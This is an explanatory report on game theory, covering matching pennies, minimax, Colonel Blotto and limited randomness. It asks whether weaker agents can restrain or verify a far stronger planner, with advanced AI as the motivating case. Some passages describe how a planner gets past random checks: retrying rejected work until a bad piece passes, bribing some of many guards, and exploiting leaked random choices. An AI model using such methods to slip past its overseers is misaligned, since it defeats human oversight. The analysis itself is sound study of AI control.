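# Can unpredictability and numbers let weaker agents check a far stronger planner?

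## The question and the game-theory terms it needs

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others choose. Kahn and Mann's *Game Theory* (1957), a section of a proposed book on military planning, describes its subject as any conflict situation, meaning one whose participants do not all have the same objectives. Much of the theory assumes that everyone involved reasons equally well, but in many real conflicts one party reasons far better than the rest.

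This report calls that party the planner. It searches more options than its opponents, looks further ahead, and models them better than they model it. Everyone who plans less well makes up the weaker side, whether that is one agent or a million. The weaker side can't expect to win by out-thinking the planner, but it may have other means. It can act at random, so that the planner can't foresee its moves. It can have many members. Or its members can act without a common plan, so that the planner has none to discover. The question is whether any of this lets the weaker side check the planner, and "check" has two meanings.

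Checking the planner can mean restraining it or verifying it. To restrain it is to stop it from doing something or to make the attempt not worthwhile. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, call these prevention and deterrence, and give door locks and criminal punishment as examples. To verify it is to find out whether what it says is true, or whether it did what it was supposed to do. A weaker party has some hope of doing this. Barak and Edelman point to a recurring theme of theoretical computer science, that verifying an answer is easier than finding one, and add that undergraduates can learn the quantum mechanics that took humanity thousands of years to discover. Restraint and verification can each succeed without the other. For example, an auditor may prove a fraud only after the money has left the country, and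 a vault door can stop a thief without revealing what the thief intended.

People ask this question about advanced AI because it may come to plan much better than the people in charge of it. Barak and Edelman doubt what they describe as the usual account of how people might lose control, in which humans and AIs fight a kind of battle that the AIs eventually win through superior ability. One reason is that they think the world is too unpredictable for very elaborate plans to help much.

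### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is about the simplest game in which a predictable player is sure to lose. Two players each lay down a coin at the same moment, heads or tails up. If the coins match, one player (the matcher) wins a dollar from the other. If they differ, the matcher pays a dollar. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter, sets out the four outcomes in a table like this one, with the matcher's result first:

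| | Opponent shows heads | Opponent shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher shows heads | +$1, −$1 | −$1, +$1 |
| Matcher shows tails | −$1, +$1 | +$1, −$1 |

The two numbers in each cell add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game, in which one player gains exactly what the other loses. The players therefore have nothing to bargain over.

Children play a version with marbles. Science News' *The tell-tale anecdote* quotes a passage from Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Purloined Letter" about an eight-year-old boy who wins every marble in his school at "even and odd". He judges how clever his opponent is and then reasons as the opponent would. If a simpleton held an even number the first time, the boy expects him to have just enough cunning to switch to odd, so he guesses odd. He expects a slightly cleverer opponent to think of switching, decide that this is too obvious, and stay with even, so he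 guesses even. When the economists Kfir Eliaz and Ariel Rubinstein had students play for 50 cents a round, the guessers had a small but real edge, winning 53% of the time.

If the matcher is a planner with the boy's method and none of his limits, it can perfectly predict whatever follows from its opponent's habits, character and past play. If the weaker player repeats a fixed pattern, such as heads, heads, tails, the planner matches every coin and collects a dollar a round. A more complicated pattern does no better. The player might follow the digits of pi, showing heads for an even digit and tails for an odd one, but a planner that knows the rule can compute the digits too.

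Even a planner who starts without knowing the rule can find it, using a method Budinich and Fortnow (2011) describe in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*. The planner lists every strategy the opponent might be following and crosses off those that disagree with the coins shown so far. It then predicts the coin that most of the remaining strategies would show next. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the list, so the planner makes few wrong guesses. The method can take an enormous amount of computation, which matters for real planners but not for a perfect one.

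Suppose instead that the weaker player tosses a fair coin each round and shows whatever comes up. Write *q* for the probability that the weaker player shows heads and *p* for the probability that the planner does. Osborne works out the planner's chance of winning the round:

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1 − *q* + *p*(2*q* − 1)

With a fair coin, *q* is 1/2, the last term disappears, and the planner wins half the time whatever it does, even if it knows that its opponent is tossing a coin. A rule that picks among actions with fixed probabilities, like the coin-tosser's, is a mixed strategy. Always showing heads is a pure strategy, which *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) treats as a mixed strategy in which one action has probability 1.

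If the coin is slightly unfair and lands heads 60% of the time, the last term is positive, and the planner does best to show heads in every round. That is its best response, the action that does best against a given strategy of the opponent. It wins 60% of the rounds and makes 20 cents a round on average. Osborne shows that for any bias, however small, the best response is to pick one side and show it every round.

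The value of a zero-sum game is the average result that each side can secure whatever the other does. John von Neumann's proof of the minimax theorem established that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, and in matching pennies it is zero. To exploit an opponent is to gain more than the value by using a regularity in the opponent's play. The planner gains a dollar a round by exploiting the fixed pattern and 20 cents a round by exploiting the unfair coin, but it can't exploit the fair coin.

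Much real behaviour lies between a fixed pattern and a fresh toss every time. Entropy measures the amount of randomness in a choice, in bits. A fair toss has one bit, a fixed pattern has none, and a toss of the 60/40 coin has about 0.97. Suppose a player tosses a fair coin twice before the game and uses the result to choose one of four patterns: all heads, all tails, alternating from heads, or alternating from tails. That player has two bits of entropy for the whole game. In a ten-round game, the planner can only guess at the first two coins, but they identify the pattern, so it wins the remaining eight rounds. Its winnings average 80 cents a round.

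The figure of 80 cents fits a general result. Budinich and Fortnow prove that a player with random bits for only a fifth of the rounds can lose at least four fifths of a dollar per round to a good enough predictor, and likewise for any other fraction. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) shows that if the entropy of the whole sequence of plays is a fraction ε below one bit per round, the opponent can win an average of at least ε dollars a round. The loss can be much larger than this lower bound. For example, the 60/40 coin has about 3% less entropy than a fair coin, but a player using it loses 20 cents on the dollar.

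All of this assumes that the planner can't predict the coin. The blog post *Dicing with death* retells a scenario by the philosopher Arif Ahmed that makes this condition explicit. Death has predicted whether you will be in Aleppo or Damascus and is waiting for you there. For a small fee you can let a coin decide where you go, and Death cannot predict how the coin will land. Paying the fee cuts your chance of dying from about 1 to 1/2. This is matching pennies with Death as the matcher, and it shows that randomness helps only if even a "perfect" predictor cannot predict the result of a random device before it is used.

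### Three claims that people run together

Someone who thinks that a crowd of erratic amateurs could hold off a brilliant strategist may have any of three claims in mind.

One claim is that unpredictable agents are hard to plan against. It concerns an agent's next act, and it can be true of an agent who is alone, like the coin-tosser. But "unpredictable" can mean either unfamiliar or random. According to an old idea about fencing, a champion has more to fear from a beginner than from the second-best fencer, because the beginner makes moves that no trained fencer would make. But the beginner may make the same odd lunge every time, and a champion who survives the first bout will be ready for it in the second. A fair coin, by contrast, is as hard to predict on the hundredth toss as on the first.

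Another claim is that many agents are hard to defeat, even if they are predictable. A burglar who knows the fixed routes of a thousand watchmen may still find no gap between them. The claim requires that the planner has to get past many of the agents and that no single trick works on them all. A thousand players of matching pennies who follow the same fixed pattern are no harder to beat than one, because the same sequence of moves beats them all.

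The remaining claim is that agents with no common plan are hard to outwit. Outwitting a group usually means learning what it intends and preparing for that, or deceiving whoever decides for it. The planner can do neither if the members have no joint intention and no leader, though it may still be able to predict each member separately. The lack of a common plan is also a disadvantage for the weaker side, because nobody arranges for members to help each other.

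Real crowds often have more than one of these properties, so people easily confuse the claims. In a single phrase, Barak and Edelman attribute the difficulty of long-range strategy both to the number of interacting agents and to how hard each one is to predict. But the properties can work against each other. If a thousand players share one coin toss, they are both numerous and unpredictable, but a planner who guesses that toss correctly beats them all. If each player tosses a separate coin, the planner can no longer beat everyone with one lucky guess, but it can predict the total number of heads fairly well. About 95 times in 100, the total will fall between 469 and 531.

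### Questions to put to each case

Wherever a weaker side relies on being unpredictable, as in that last example, it matters whether the planner needs to predict single acts or only totals. A life insurer doesn't need to know which of its customers will die this year, only roughly how many. A secret police force trying to catch a courier has to know which road the courier will take, while a party trying to win an election needs to know only roughly how many people will vote for it. If people choose independently and at random, the courier is harder to catch, but the vote total becomes easier to forecast as the number of voters grows.

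It also matters which side is ruined by one failure. Ahmed's traveller does well to toss the coin once, but if Death sets the same trap every day for ten days, a traveller who tosses every time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving. If instead a smuggler goes to prison the first time a guard picks the right bag, the same even odds on each trip mean that the smuggler will probably be caught within a few trips.

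Average results can be a poor guide to whether a player survives repeated play. Kahn and Mann alter matching pennies so that the matcher wins two dollars on a pair of heads, wins nothing on a pair of tails, and still pays a dollar on a mismatch. The matcher's safest mixture is to show heads a quarter of the time, which loses 25 cents a round on average. They then give each player two dollars and let them play until one is bankrupt. If both players keep to the mixtures that were best for a single round, the matcher goes broke a little more than four times in five. The opponent can do better by showing tails almost always and heads only rarely. The matcher then has practically no chance of surviving, because the opponent can lose money only on the rare rounds when it shows heads.

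Alon, Emek and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Leakage in Games* that the planner gains no advantage in a zero-sum game from knowing the weaker side's probabilities, provided the weaker side has chosen them well. But the planner can gain an advantage from leakage, which is information about the outcome of a random choice that reaches the opponent before it acts. In matching pennies, a matcher who sees the other coin before playing wins every time, even if the toss was fair.

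A planner's chance of getting past a random check also depends on whether it can retry. If its chance on each attempt is 10% and the first failure rules out further attempts, its overall chance is 10%. If it can try ten times without penalty, its chance of getting through at least once is 65%, even if it learns nothing from its failures. Retries affect verification as much as restraint, since a planner that may resubmit rejected work can keep trying until a bad piece passes.

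The last question is whether the planner can pay people to change sides. In two-player matching pennies it can't, because any bribe large enough to tempt the opponent would cost the planner at least what it stood to win. With many opponents, it can offer some of them a share of what it takes from the others. How much protection numbers give then depends on how many people the planner has to bribe. If a vault opens only when all ten guards turn their keys, the planner has to bribe all ten, but if any one key opens it, the planner can bribe whichever guard it chooses.

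## What a random strategy guarantees against any opponent

The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, extends the fair coin's guarantee in matching pennies to every finite two-player zero-sum game. Write *p* for one player's mixed strategy, *q* for the opponent's, and *E*(*p*, *q*) for the first player's average winnings when the two meet. The theorem is the equation

max over *p* of [min over *q* of *E*(*p*, *q*)] = min over *q* of [max over *p* of *E*(*p*, *q*)]

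and the number on both sides is the value of the game. On the left, the first player commits to a mixture, and the opponent, who knows it, picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent has to commit first. If players could use only fixed choices, the two sides would often differ. In matching pennies, for example, whoever has to announce a coin first loses a dollar. Once players can mix, committing first costs nothing.

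The guarantee doesn't depend on how clever the opponent is. Against a given mixture, each of the opponent's actions has a definite average result, and the guarantee is the worst of these results for the weaker side. Even a brilliant opponent has to choose from these actions. Mixing them doesn't help the opponent, since an average of several results is never worse than the worst of them. The weaker side can therefore find the guarantee by checking the opponent's actions one at a time, without a theory of how the opponent thinks.

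### Guarding one of two sites

Suppose a defender can guard only one of two sites, one worth 3 and the other worth 1. An attacker strikes one site and takes it if nobody is guarding it. The defender's losses are:

| | Attacker strikes the site worth 3 | Attacker strikes the site worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guards the site worth 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Defender guards the site worth 1 | 3 | 0 |

If the attacker can foresee a fixed choice, the defender does best to guard the valuable site every time and lose the other, for a loss of 1. Suppose the defender instead guards the valuable site with probability *p*. The expected loss is then 3(1 − *p*) if the attacker strikes that site and *p* if the attacker strikes the other. Raising *p* lowers the first loss and raises the second, so the defender does best where they are equal, at *p* = 3/4. The expected loss is then 0.75 whichever site the attacker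 strikes. No other mixture gives the defender a better guarantee, because the attacker can ensure an expected loss of 0.75 by striking the valuable site with probability 1/4.

But randomizing improves on the fixed choice only if the defender guards the valuable site with a probability between 2/3 and 1. A defender who tosses a fair coin loses 1.5 on average to an attacker who always goes for the valuable site, which is worse than the fixed choice.

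Even the best mixture does not exploit an opponent's mistakes. An attacker who strikes the valuable site every time still takes 0.75 on average, although a defender who noticed the habit could always guard that site and lose nothing. The 0.75 is also only an average. The mixture leaves the valuable site open a quarter of the time, risking a loss of 3, while a defender who always guards that site never loses more than 1. A defender whom a loss of 3 would ruin may prefer to give up the less valuable site.

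### Colonel Blotto: fighting with fewer resources

The Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel proposed in 1921, is the standard model of a contest between unequal forces. Two commanders each divide their forces among several battlefields without seeing the other's choice. Whoever sends the larger force to a field wins it, and each commander wants to win as many fields as possible. According to Schwartz, Loiseau and Sastry's *The Heterogeneous Colonel Blotto Game*, Borel and Jean Ville solved the game for equal forces and three fields in 1938, and others extended the solution to any number of fields in 1950. The economist Brian Roberson solved the game for unequal forces and any number of fields only in 2006.

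Suppose two commanders divide their forces among ten fields, the stronger with 100 units and the weaker with 50. Each can exploit the other's plan if they foresee it. If the stronger commander puts 10 units on every field, the weaker can put 12 on each of four fields and take those. If the weaker commander puts 5 on every field, the stronger can take all ten by putting 6 on each.

Suppose the weaker side has total force *X*<sub>A</sub> and the stronger side has *X*<sub>B</sub>, to be divided among *n* fields. *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) restates Roberson's solution, which fixes each side's marginal distributions, meaning the odds for how much it sends to any one field. The stronger side sends anything from zero to 2*X*<sub>B</sub>/*n*, with every amount equally likely. The weaker side sends nothing with probability 1 − *X*<sub>A</sub>/*X*<sub>B</sub>,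 and otherwise chooses an amount the same way the stronger side does. In the example, the range is 0 to 20 units and the weaker side abandons each field half the time. Where it does fight, it has an even chance of winning, so on average it wins a quarter of the fields. In general, its expected share is *X*<sub>A</sub>/(2*X*<sub>B</sub>).

The stronger side can't improve on this. The weaker side leaves each field empty half the time, so even a token force has a 1/2 chance of taking it. Each unit the stronger side adds to a field, up to 20, raises that chance by 1/40. Its 100 units therefore win an average of 2.5 fields beyond the 5 it would win with token forces, however it divides them, as long as it puts no more than 20 on any field, since units beyond that add nothing.

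The weaker side abandons some fields because, to have an even chance on a field, it must be able to send as much as the stronger side might, and it has enough forces to do that on only half of them. It must choose the fields at random, since a planner that knew which ones were empty could take them with small forces and outnumber the weaker side on the rest. Kovenock and Roberson call this a "guerrilla warfare" strategy, though real guerrillas have means that are not in the model.

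The weaker commander can't draw the ten amounts independently, because they must add up to 50 every time. Much of Roberson's proof is devoted to showing that the commander can stay within this budget and still have the right odds on every field. Von Neumann's theorem applies when forces come in whole units, as in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (2025), but it doesn't directly cover forces that can be divided into any fraction, because each side then has infinitely many actions.

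The formula holds for three or more fields and only while *X*<sub>A</sub>/*X*<sub>B</sub> is above 2/*n*. In a correction to his paper, Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, gives the weaker side's share just below that limit as 2/*n* − 2*X*<sub>B</sub>/(*n*²*X*<sub>A</sub>), which shrinks faster. The weaker side then fights on only two fields at a time, on average. Once it has no more than 1/*n* of the stronger side's force, the stronger side can match its whole army on every field, and Roberson and Kvasov (2010), in *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game*, call the game trivial. For ten fields the shares come out as follows:

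| Weaker side's force, as a fraction of the stronger side's | Expected share of ten fields |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 1/2 | 25% |
| 1/4 | 12.5% |
| 1/5 | 10% |
| 1/8 | 4% |
| 1/10 | 0% |

More battlefields help a very weak side. With an eighth of the stronger side's force, it wins nothing on eight fields, 4% of ten fields, and 6.25% of sixteen or more. Schwartz and colleagues show that the main formula still holds when fields differ in value, if there are enough fields of each value (always at least three).

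The result depends on the larger force always winning each field. Kovenock and Roberson also describe a version with noisy battles, in which a side's chance of taking a field equals its share of the forces there. Neither side then needs to randomize. Each divides its force in proportion to what the fields are worth, and a side with half its opponent's force wins a third of the total value on average. In this case, the weaker side gains more from chance in the battles than it did from secrecy in the earlier version.

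### When only a majority counts

Winning a quarter of the fields is useful if each field has value by itself, but it may be worth nothing if the commander who takes more than half of them wins everything, as in an election decided by the number of districts won. If the stronger side has 110 units and the weaker side has 55 on eleven fields, the stronger side can openly place 10 units on each field. The weaker side would need more than 60 units to win six fields, so it loses every time. If each field counted separately, the same 55 units would win 2.75 fields on average.

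With this kind of scoring, the weaker side needs somewhat more than half of its opponent's force to have any chance, and with three fields it needs more than two thirds. What happens above the threshold is less clear. Weinstein's *Two notes on the blotto game* gives some results for unequal budgets, but in 2010 Kovenock and Roberson described the majority game as largely an open problem.

The scoring can also favour the weaker side. If the weaker side needs to win only one of the eleven fields, it can put all 55 units on a field chosen at random. The stronger side can match that force on at most two fields, so the weaker side succeeds at least nine times in eleven. Kovenock and Roberson compare this kind of contest to defending a power grid or a pipeline, where losing one component may disable the whole network. In the model they discuss, if forces cost money and the defender values the network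 highly enough, the attacker never strikes more than one target at a time and picks it at random.

### Limits of the guarantee

The value that a random strategy guarantees may still be a loss. On ten fields, a side with a tenth of its opponent's force loses every field however it randomizes. The defender of the two sites loses 0.75 per attack, so it will lose about 75 over a hundred attacks.

In games of perfect information, such as chess, randomizing adds nothing to optimal play. Both players see the whole position and move in turn, so the opponent sees every move before answering it and gains nothing by having predicted it. In principle, one can work back from the final positions and mark every earlier one as a win, a draw or a loss. Each position then has at least one move that is as good as any random mixture of moves. A weak player who varies the opening at random may spoil the opponent's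 preparation, but still has to find good moves afterwards.

Finding the best mixture also takes planning, which the weaker side is bad at. The two-site game can be solved with a line of algebra, but Colonel Blotto with unequal forces took 85 years to solve. Misjudging what the sites are worth also raises the possible loss. If the less valuable site is really worth 2, a defender who still guards the other one three quarters of the time can lose 1.5 per attack, compared with 1.2 under the correct mixture.

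The guarantee covers only the game that the weaker side has modelled, so I expect the worst trouble against a planner to come from actions left out of the model. Suppose the defender has overlooked a third site worth 2. The attacker can take it every time, however the defender mixes between the two known sites, and a planner is the kind of attacker most likely to find it.

### Whether an ideal reasoner would ever randomize

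Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, argued in *Worse Than Random* (2008) that randomness improves a method only if some step of it does worse than chance, and that whoever can identify that step can usually replace it with something better than chance. His example is a push-button lock with 160,000 possible combinations. A lockpicker who keeps entering 0-0-0-0 would do better to enter combinations at random. But a lockpicker who realizes that a combination that has failed once will fail again can do better still by trying each combination once, in order. That takes about 80,000 tries on average, against 160,000 for random entry.

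The philosopher Thomas Icard sets out the formal argument in *Why Be Random?* (2019). An ideal Bayesian reasoner assigns a probability to every way the world might be and picks the action with the best expected result. The expected result of a mixture is a weighted average of its actions' expected results, so it can't exceed the best of them. Suppose the defender of the two sites thinks the attacker is equally likely to strike either one. The defender then expects to lose 0.5 on average by guarding the valuable site, but 0.75 by using the 3/4 mixture. The mixture does as well as the best fixed choice only if the defender puts the chance of a strike on the valuable site at exactly 1/4.

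Icard accepts the argument for a reasoner with unlimited resources, but says real agents should still randomize in two situations. One is when they have no time to think further and the best option they have found is a random one. A footballer taking a penalty can't work out what the goalkeeper expects, but picking a side at random gives an even chance of fooling them.

The other case is when memory is limited, even for an agent that can plan perfectly. Icard imagines an agent trying to tell whether a coin lands heads 99% or 90% of the time, with only enough memory to hold its current guess. The best fixed rule is to guess 99% until the first tails and 90% from then on. Since tails eventually turns up with either coin, this rule is hardly better than chance after 500 tosses. If the agent instead has about a 3% chance of returning to the 99% guess each time the coin lands heads, it is right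 at least 77% of the time.

In other cases the apparent benefit of randomness comes from an assumption about opponents. Yudkowsky's example in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008) is a method for combining the yes-or-no predictions of several experts. Every expert starts with the same weight, each wrong prediction halves that expert's weight, and the method picks the answer with more total weight. With 16 experts, the best of whom makes 10 mistakes, the method provably makes no more than about 34. A randomized version, which picks each answer with probability proportional to its weight, provably makes no more than about 19 on average.

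Yudkowsky points out that both limits describe the worst case, in which the world acts like an opponent who can predict every fixed choice but not the random draws. If that opponent also had the random numbers, the better limit would no longer hold. When no opponent is choosing the cases, Yudkowsky expects the fixed version to do better, and it did in a reader's simulation of experts with independent errors.

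The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in the comments that randomness provably never helps on average when one knows how likely each input is, but can help a great deal in the worst case. Applied to a string of 1,000 digits, his example has exactly 250 ones, all in the same half, and the task is to find out which half. Checking the digits in any fixed order may take 251 looks, because the ones may be in the places checked last. Checking at random takes about four looks on average. Yudkowsky didn't dispute this, but wanted people to say openly that "worst case" means an adversary who can read everything except the random bits. Aaronson agreed that his field usually assumes such an adversary, and said this was because researchers don't presume to know which inputs they will get.

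Where there is no adversary, researchers are still testing how far using a problem's structure can replace randomness. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, says it aims to outperform random sampling at understanding what neural networks output. According to the summary of a talk on *Low probability estimation*, ARC conjectures that a method that uses the underlying structure can estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling can.

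However, the Bayesian argument assumes that the attacker's choice stays the same whatever the defender decides, which may not hold when the attacker is a planner. Icard states this assumption and notes that it fails in rock-paper-scissors against someone who learns your strategy before choosing. In that case, playing all three moves with equal probability is clearly best. Yudkowsky makes the same exception, writing that "entropy can act as an antidote to intelligence".

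A puzzle in *Deterministic Strategies Can Be Suboptimal* isolates the effect of moving second. An opponent who knows your method picks two different numbers, a fair coin decides which one you see, and you guess whether it is the larger. Any deterministic rule gives the same answer for both numbers in some pair, so the opponent picks such a pair and you are right exactly half the time. If you instead guess "larger" with a probability that rises steadily with the number you see, you are more likely to say "larger" when you see the larger number, so you are right more than half the time for any pair. With one such rule, you are right about 62% of the time if the numbers are 0 and 1.

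The edge can be tiny, since the opponent may choose numbers that are very close together, but no fixed rule has any edge against this opponent. One commenter explains that the opponent in effect moves second, and that a fixed rule could do as well as a random one only if the order of moves were reversed.

Randomizing can also help against an opponent who is not a superintelligence. *The Power of Noise* (2014), an essay replying to Yudkowsky, accepts the Bayesian argument within its scope, but points out that anyone who keeps losing at rock-paper-scissors can stop losing by randomizing, and that people often meet someone who plays better than they do. The opponent may not even need to see the strategy. Icard observes that if your adversary is good at predicting you, your own inclination towards an option is evidence that the adversary has anticipated it. So a defender who reasons that they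 should guard the valuable site should expect an attack on the other one.

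## How much randomness is needed, and whether people can supply it

Each round of matching pennies takes a fresh toss, and a player who runs short of tosses loses money to a good enough predictor. Budinich and Fortnow's proof explains why. The planner always bets with the majority of the strategies its opponent might still be following. If that majority is a fraction *p* of them, the planner wins 2*p* − 1 dollars on average. It also learns something from seeing the coin, and the amount it learns is *H*(*p*), the entropy of a toss that lands one way with probability *p*. For every *p* from 1/2 to 1,

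(2*p* − 1) + *H*(*p*) ≥ 1

so each round brings the planner at least one unit of money and information combined. But there is only so much to learn. Once the planner has learned all the randomness its opponent started with, everything further has to come as money.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the weaker player has 50 random bits. The planner collects at least 100 units, and at most 50 of them can be information, so it wins at least $50, which means winning about 75 rounds and losing 25. The weaker player can hold the loss to $50 by tossing a fair coin in 50 rounds and following a fixed pattern in the rest. The planner then wins half of the random rounds and all of the others.

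Spreading the same randomness evenly over every round is much worse. A coin that lands heads 89% of the time has half a bit of entropy, so 100 tosses also use 50 bits. But the planner can call heads every time, win about 89 rounds and end up about $78 ahead. A player short of randomness should therefore use it to play some of the rounds completely at random.

### The budget in other games

Neyman and Okada (2000), in *Repeated Games with Bounded Entropy*, worked out the best use of limited randomness in any two-player zero-sum game. They calculated how much a player can guarantee in a single round with a given amount of entropy, then let the player divide the total entropy unevenly between rounds. In matching pennies, the best division makes the player's loss proportional to the shortfall in entropy.

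The defender of two sites, worth 3 and 1, needs less randomness. Guarding the valuable site with probability 3/4 takes about 0.81 bits per attack, or 81 bits for a hundred attacks, and limits the expected loss to 75. A defender with half that much randomness can use this strategy for 50 attacks and always guard the valuable site for the other 50, for a total expected loss of 87.5. Spreading the randomness evenly over all hundred attacks would mean guarding the valuable site about 92% of the time, and the expected loss would be about 92.

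Hubáček, Naor and Ullman prove in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* that, for every two-player zero-sum game, if optimal play takes at least β bits of randomness in one round, then it takes at least *n*β bits in *n* rounds. Their proof relies on the fact that in an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If the players depart from an equilibrium of the single-round game in some round, one of them can profit in that round and then play a safe mixture without losing anything in later rounds. So a repeated game can be in equilibrium only if the players randomize fully in every round they actually reach.

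The argument can fail when the players have something to gain from each other. In one of the paper's examples, both players earn 3 a round by cooperating, and either can earn 6 in a single round by cheating. They cooperate until the last round, when each tosses one coin. If either cheats before then, the other punishes them for the rest of the game. Each player therefore needs only one coin toss, however long the game lasts. The threat of punishment replaces randomness in the earlier rounds, but it works only if the weaker side can punish and the planner has something to lose.

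### A planner with limited memory

These results assume an opponent with unlimited memory and computing power. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) instead models both players as finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. A machine's current state determines its action, and that state and the opponent's action together determine its next state. Each player picks an automaton before the game, possibly at random, and the two machines then play forever.

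Ben-Porath showed that to exploit a weaker player with *n* states, the stronger player needs a number of states that grows exponentially with *n*. Any fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*¹⁰, gives it almost no advantage once *n* is large.

In matching pennies, the weaker player can defend itself by tossing a fair coin *n* times before the game and building a machine that plays those *n* results in order, over and over. The stronger machine's state at the start of each cycle fixes how it will play the next *n* rounds. Any given state does noticeably well against only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and this fraction shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. So unless the stronger machine has exponentially many states, none of them will do noticeably well against most sequences.

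With enough states, the stronger player can win almost every round. Ben-Porath's method is to list every machine the opponent might be using, play perfectly against the first until a round is lost, and then move on to the next. Makarov notes in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (2020) that this takes up to *n*²ⁿ⁺² × 2ⁿ states in matching pennies. A planner designed to win every round needs far fewer, because it can ignore how its opponent would behave after winning one. Makarov proves that about 2ⁿ states, times some power of *n*, are enough to win all but finitely many rounds against every machine with *n* states, and that no machine can do this with substantially fewer than 2ⁿ.

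Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, show that a machine below that size, with about 1.999ⁿ states, already wins nearly every round on average. They leave open how well the stronger player can predict with far fewer states.

A computer can easily have exponentially many states, because a memory of *b* bits can be in 2ᵇ different states. It needs only 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, to have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states. A planner with that much memory can record a cycle of 1,000 coins and match every coin from the second cycle on. Ben-Porath's theorem protects the weaker side from an opponent that can't keep such a record, but any modern computer program can easily keep one.

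### Stretching a short secret

Limits on the planner's computing time protect the weaker side much better. A pseudorandom generator is a procedure that turns a short random seed into a long sequence that no feasible computation can tell from fair coin tosses. A computation is feasible if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the game. A planner bound by that limit can't predict the sequence any better than by guessing, even if it knows the procedure, as long as it doesn't know the seed.

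Such generators depend on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. One construction that Budinich and Fortnow describe starts with a one-way function *f* that never sends two inputs to the same output. The seed consists of two random bit strings, *x* and *y*. The player applies *f* to *x*, then to the result, and so on, once for each coin needed. Each result yields one coin, determined by whether it has an odd or even number of 1s in the positions where *y* has a 1. The player then shows the coins in reverse order. To predict the next coin, the planner would have to reverse *f*, which is infeasible.

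If one-way functions exist, the weaker player can keep the planner's average gain per round negligible in an *n*-round game by using a pseudorandom generator with a seed of *n*<sup>δ</sup> random bits, for any δ > 0, provided *n* is large enough. With δ = 1/2, for example, a million rounds would take a thousand random bits. This suits the weaker player because running the generator takes little computing power and breaking it takes an enormous amount.

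Conversely, if there are no one-way functions, a planner with feasible computing power can exploit anyone whose supply of random bits grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The planner infers what the seed must be like from the opponent's play, then plays a best response. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman prove this for nearly all two-player zero-sum games, but the gain they guarantee may be very small. They left open whether such a planner can always win a fixed amount per round, as one with unlimited computing power can.

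Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check, and nobody has proved that either. The main evidence for one-way functions is that people have tried for decades to reverse the best candidates and failed.

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for *n* variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve it in the worst case grows exponentially with *n*. Anthropic's paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose time grows more slowly than exponentially. OpenAI's refutation came with a computer-checked proof, and other researchers posted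 simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

This weakens the case for some generators, because a planner can turn the search for a seed into a 3-SAT problem. But that problem has roughly one variable for each step of the generator's computation, not one for each bit of the seed. If a generator takes 100,000 steps to process a 128-bit seed, the new method may well be slower than trying every seed. The method most threatens very simple generators, whose number of steps is only a small multiple of the seed's length. For these, the time needed to find the seed no longer grows exponentially with its length, so the weaker side may need longer seeds. For example, if an attack took 2 to the power of the square root of the seed length, a seed would need 16,384 bits, which is only two kilobytes, to withstand 2¹²⁸ steps.

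The refutation doesn't rule out one-way functions. That would take a way of reversing every candidate in feasible time, and a running time that grows more slowly than exponentially can still be far from feasible. The results for planners with unlimited computing power don't change. Such a planner can try every seed, so a player with 50 truly random bits still loses at least $50 over a hundred rounds, whatever generator they use.

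### How well people randomize

In the 1950s, two engineers at Bell Labs built machines to test whether people are predictable when they choose without a coin or a random number generator. David Hagelbarger's machine played matching pennies against people and looked for habits, such as repeating a choice after a win. In *SEER, A Sequence Extrapolating Robot* (1956), Hagelbarger reported that the machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53.3%. The edge is small, but luck alone would produce one that large less than once in a billion runs of 9,795 rounds.

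Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler version and described it in *A Mind-Reading (?) Machine* (1953). It distinguished eight situations, according to whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether they had switched in between. For each situation, it recorded what the player had done the last two times it arose. If the player had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted they would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random. This beat most people, but the machine's fixed rules made it exploitable too. Shannon calculated that a player who kept track of all eight records could win three rounds for every one they lost.

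Later programs do better. In *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020), 52 people each played 300 rounds against a program that ran several simple predictors. Each predictor guessed the person's next move from a different number of previous moves, and in each round the program followed whichever predictor had done best recently. The program finished ahead of more than 95% of the players, although any of them could have broken even on average by rolling a die to choose their moves.

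Professional athletes have more practice and more at stake. *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) studied serves in ten matches between top male tennis players. A server who wins more points by serving to one side of the receiver should serve there more often, until the receiver adjusts and the advantage disappears. With the best mixture, serves to either side should win equally often. The serves were sorted into 40 groups by match, server and the side of the court the player served from, and the two win rates differed significantly in only one group. About two groups would show such a difference by chance even if every server used the best mixture. But the players switched sides too often for their serves to be random, a mistake people also usually make when asked to imitate coin flips.

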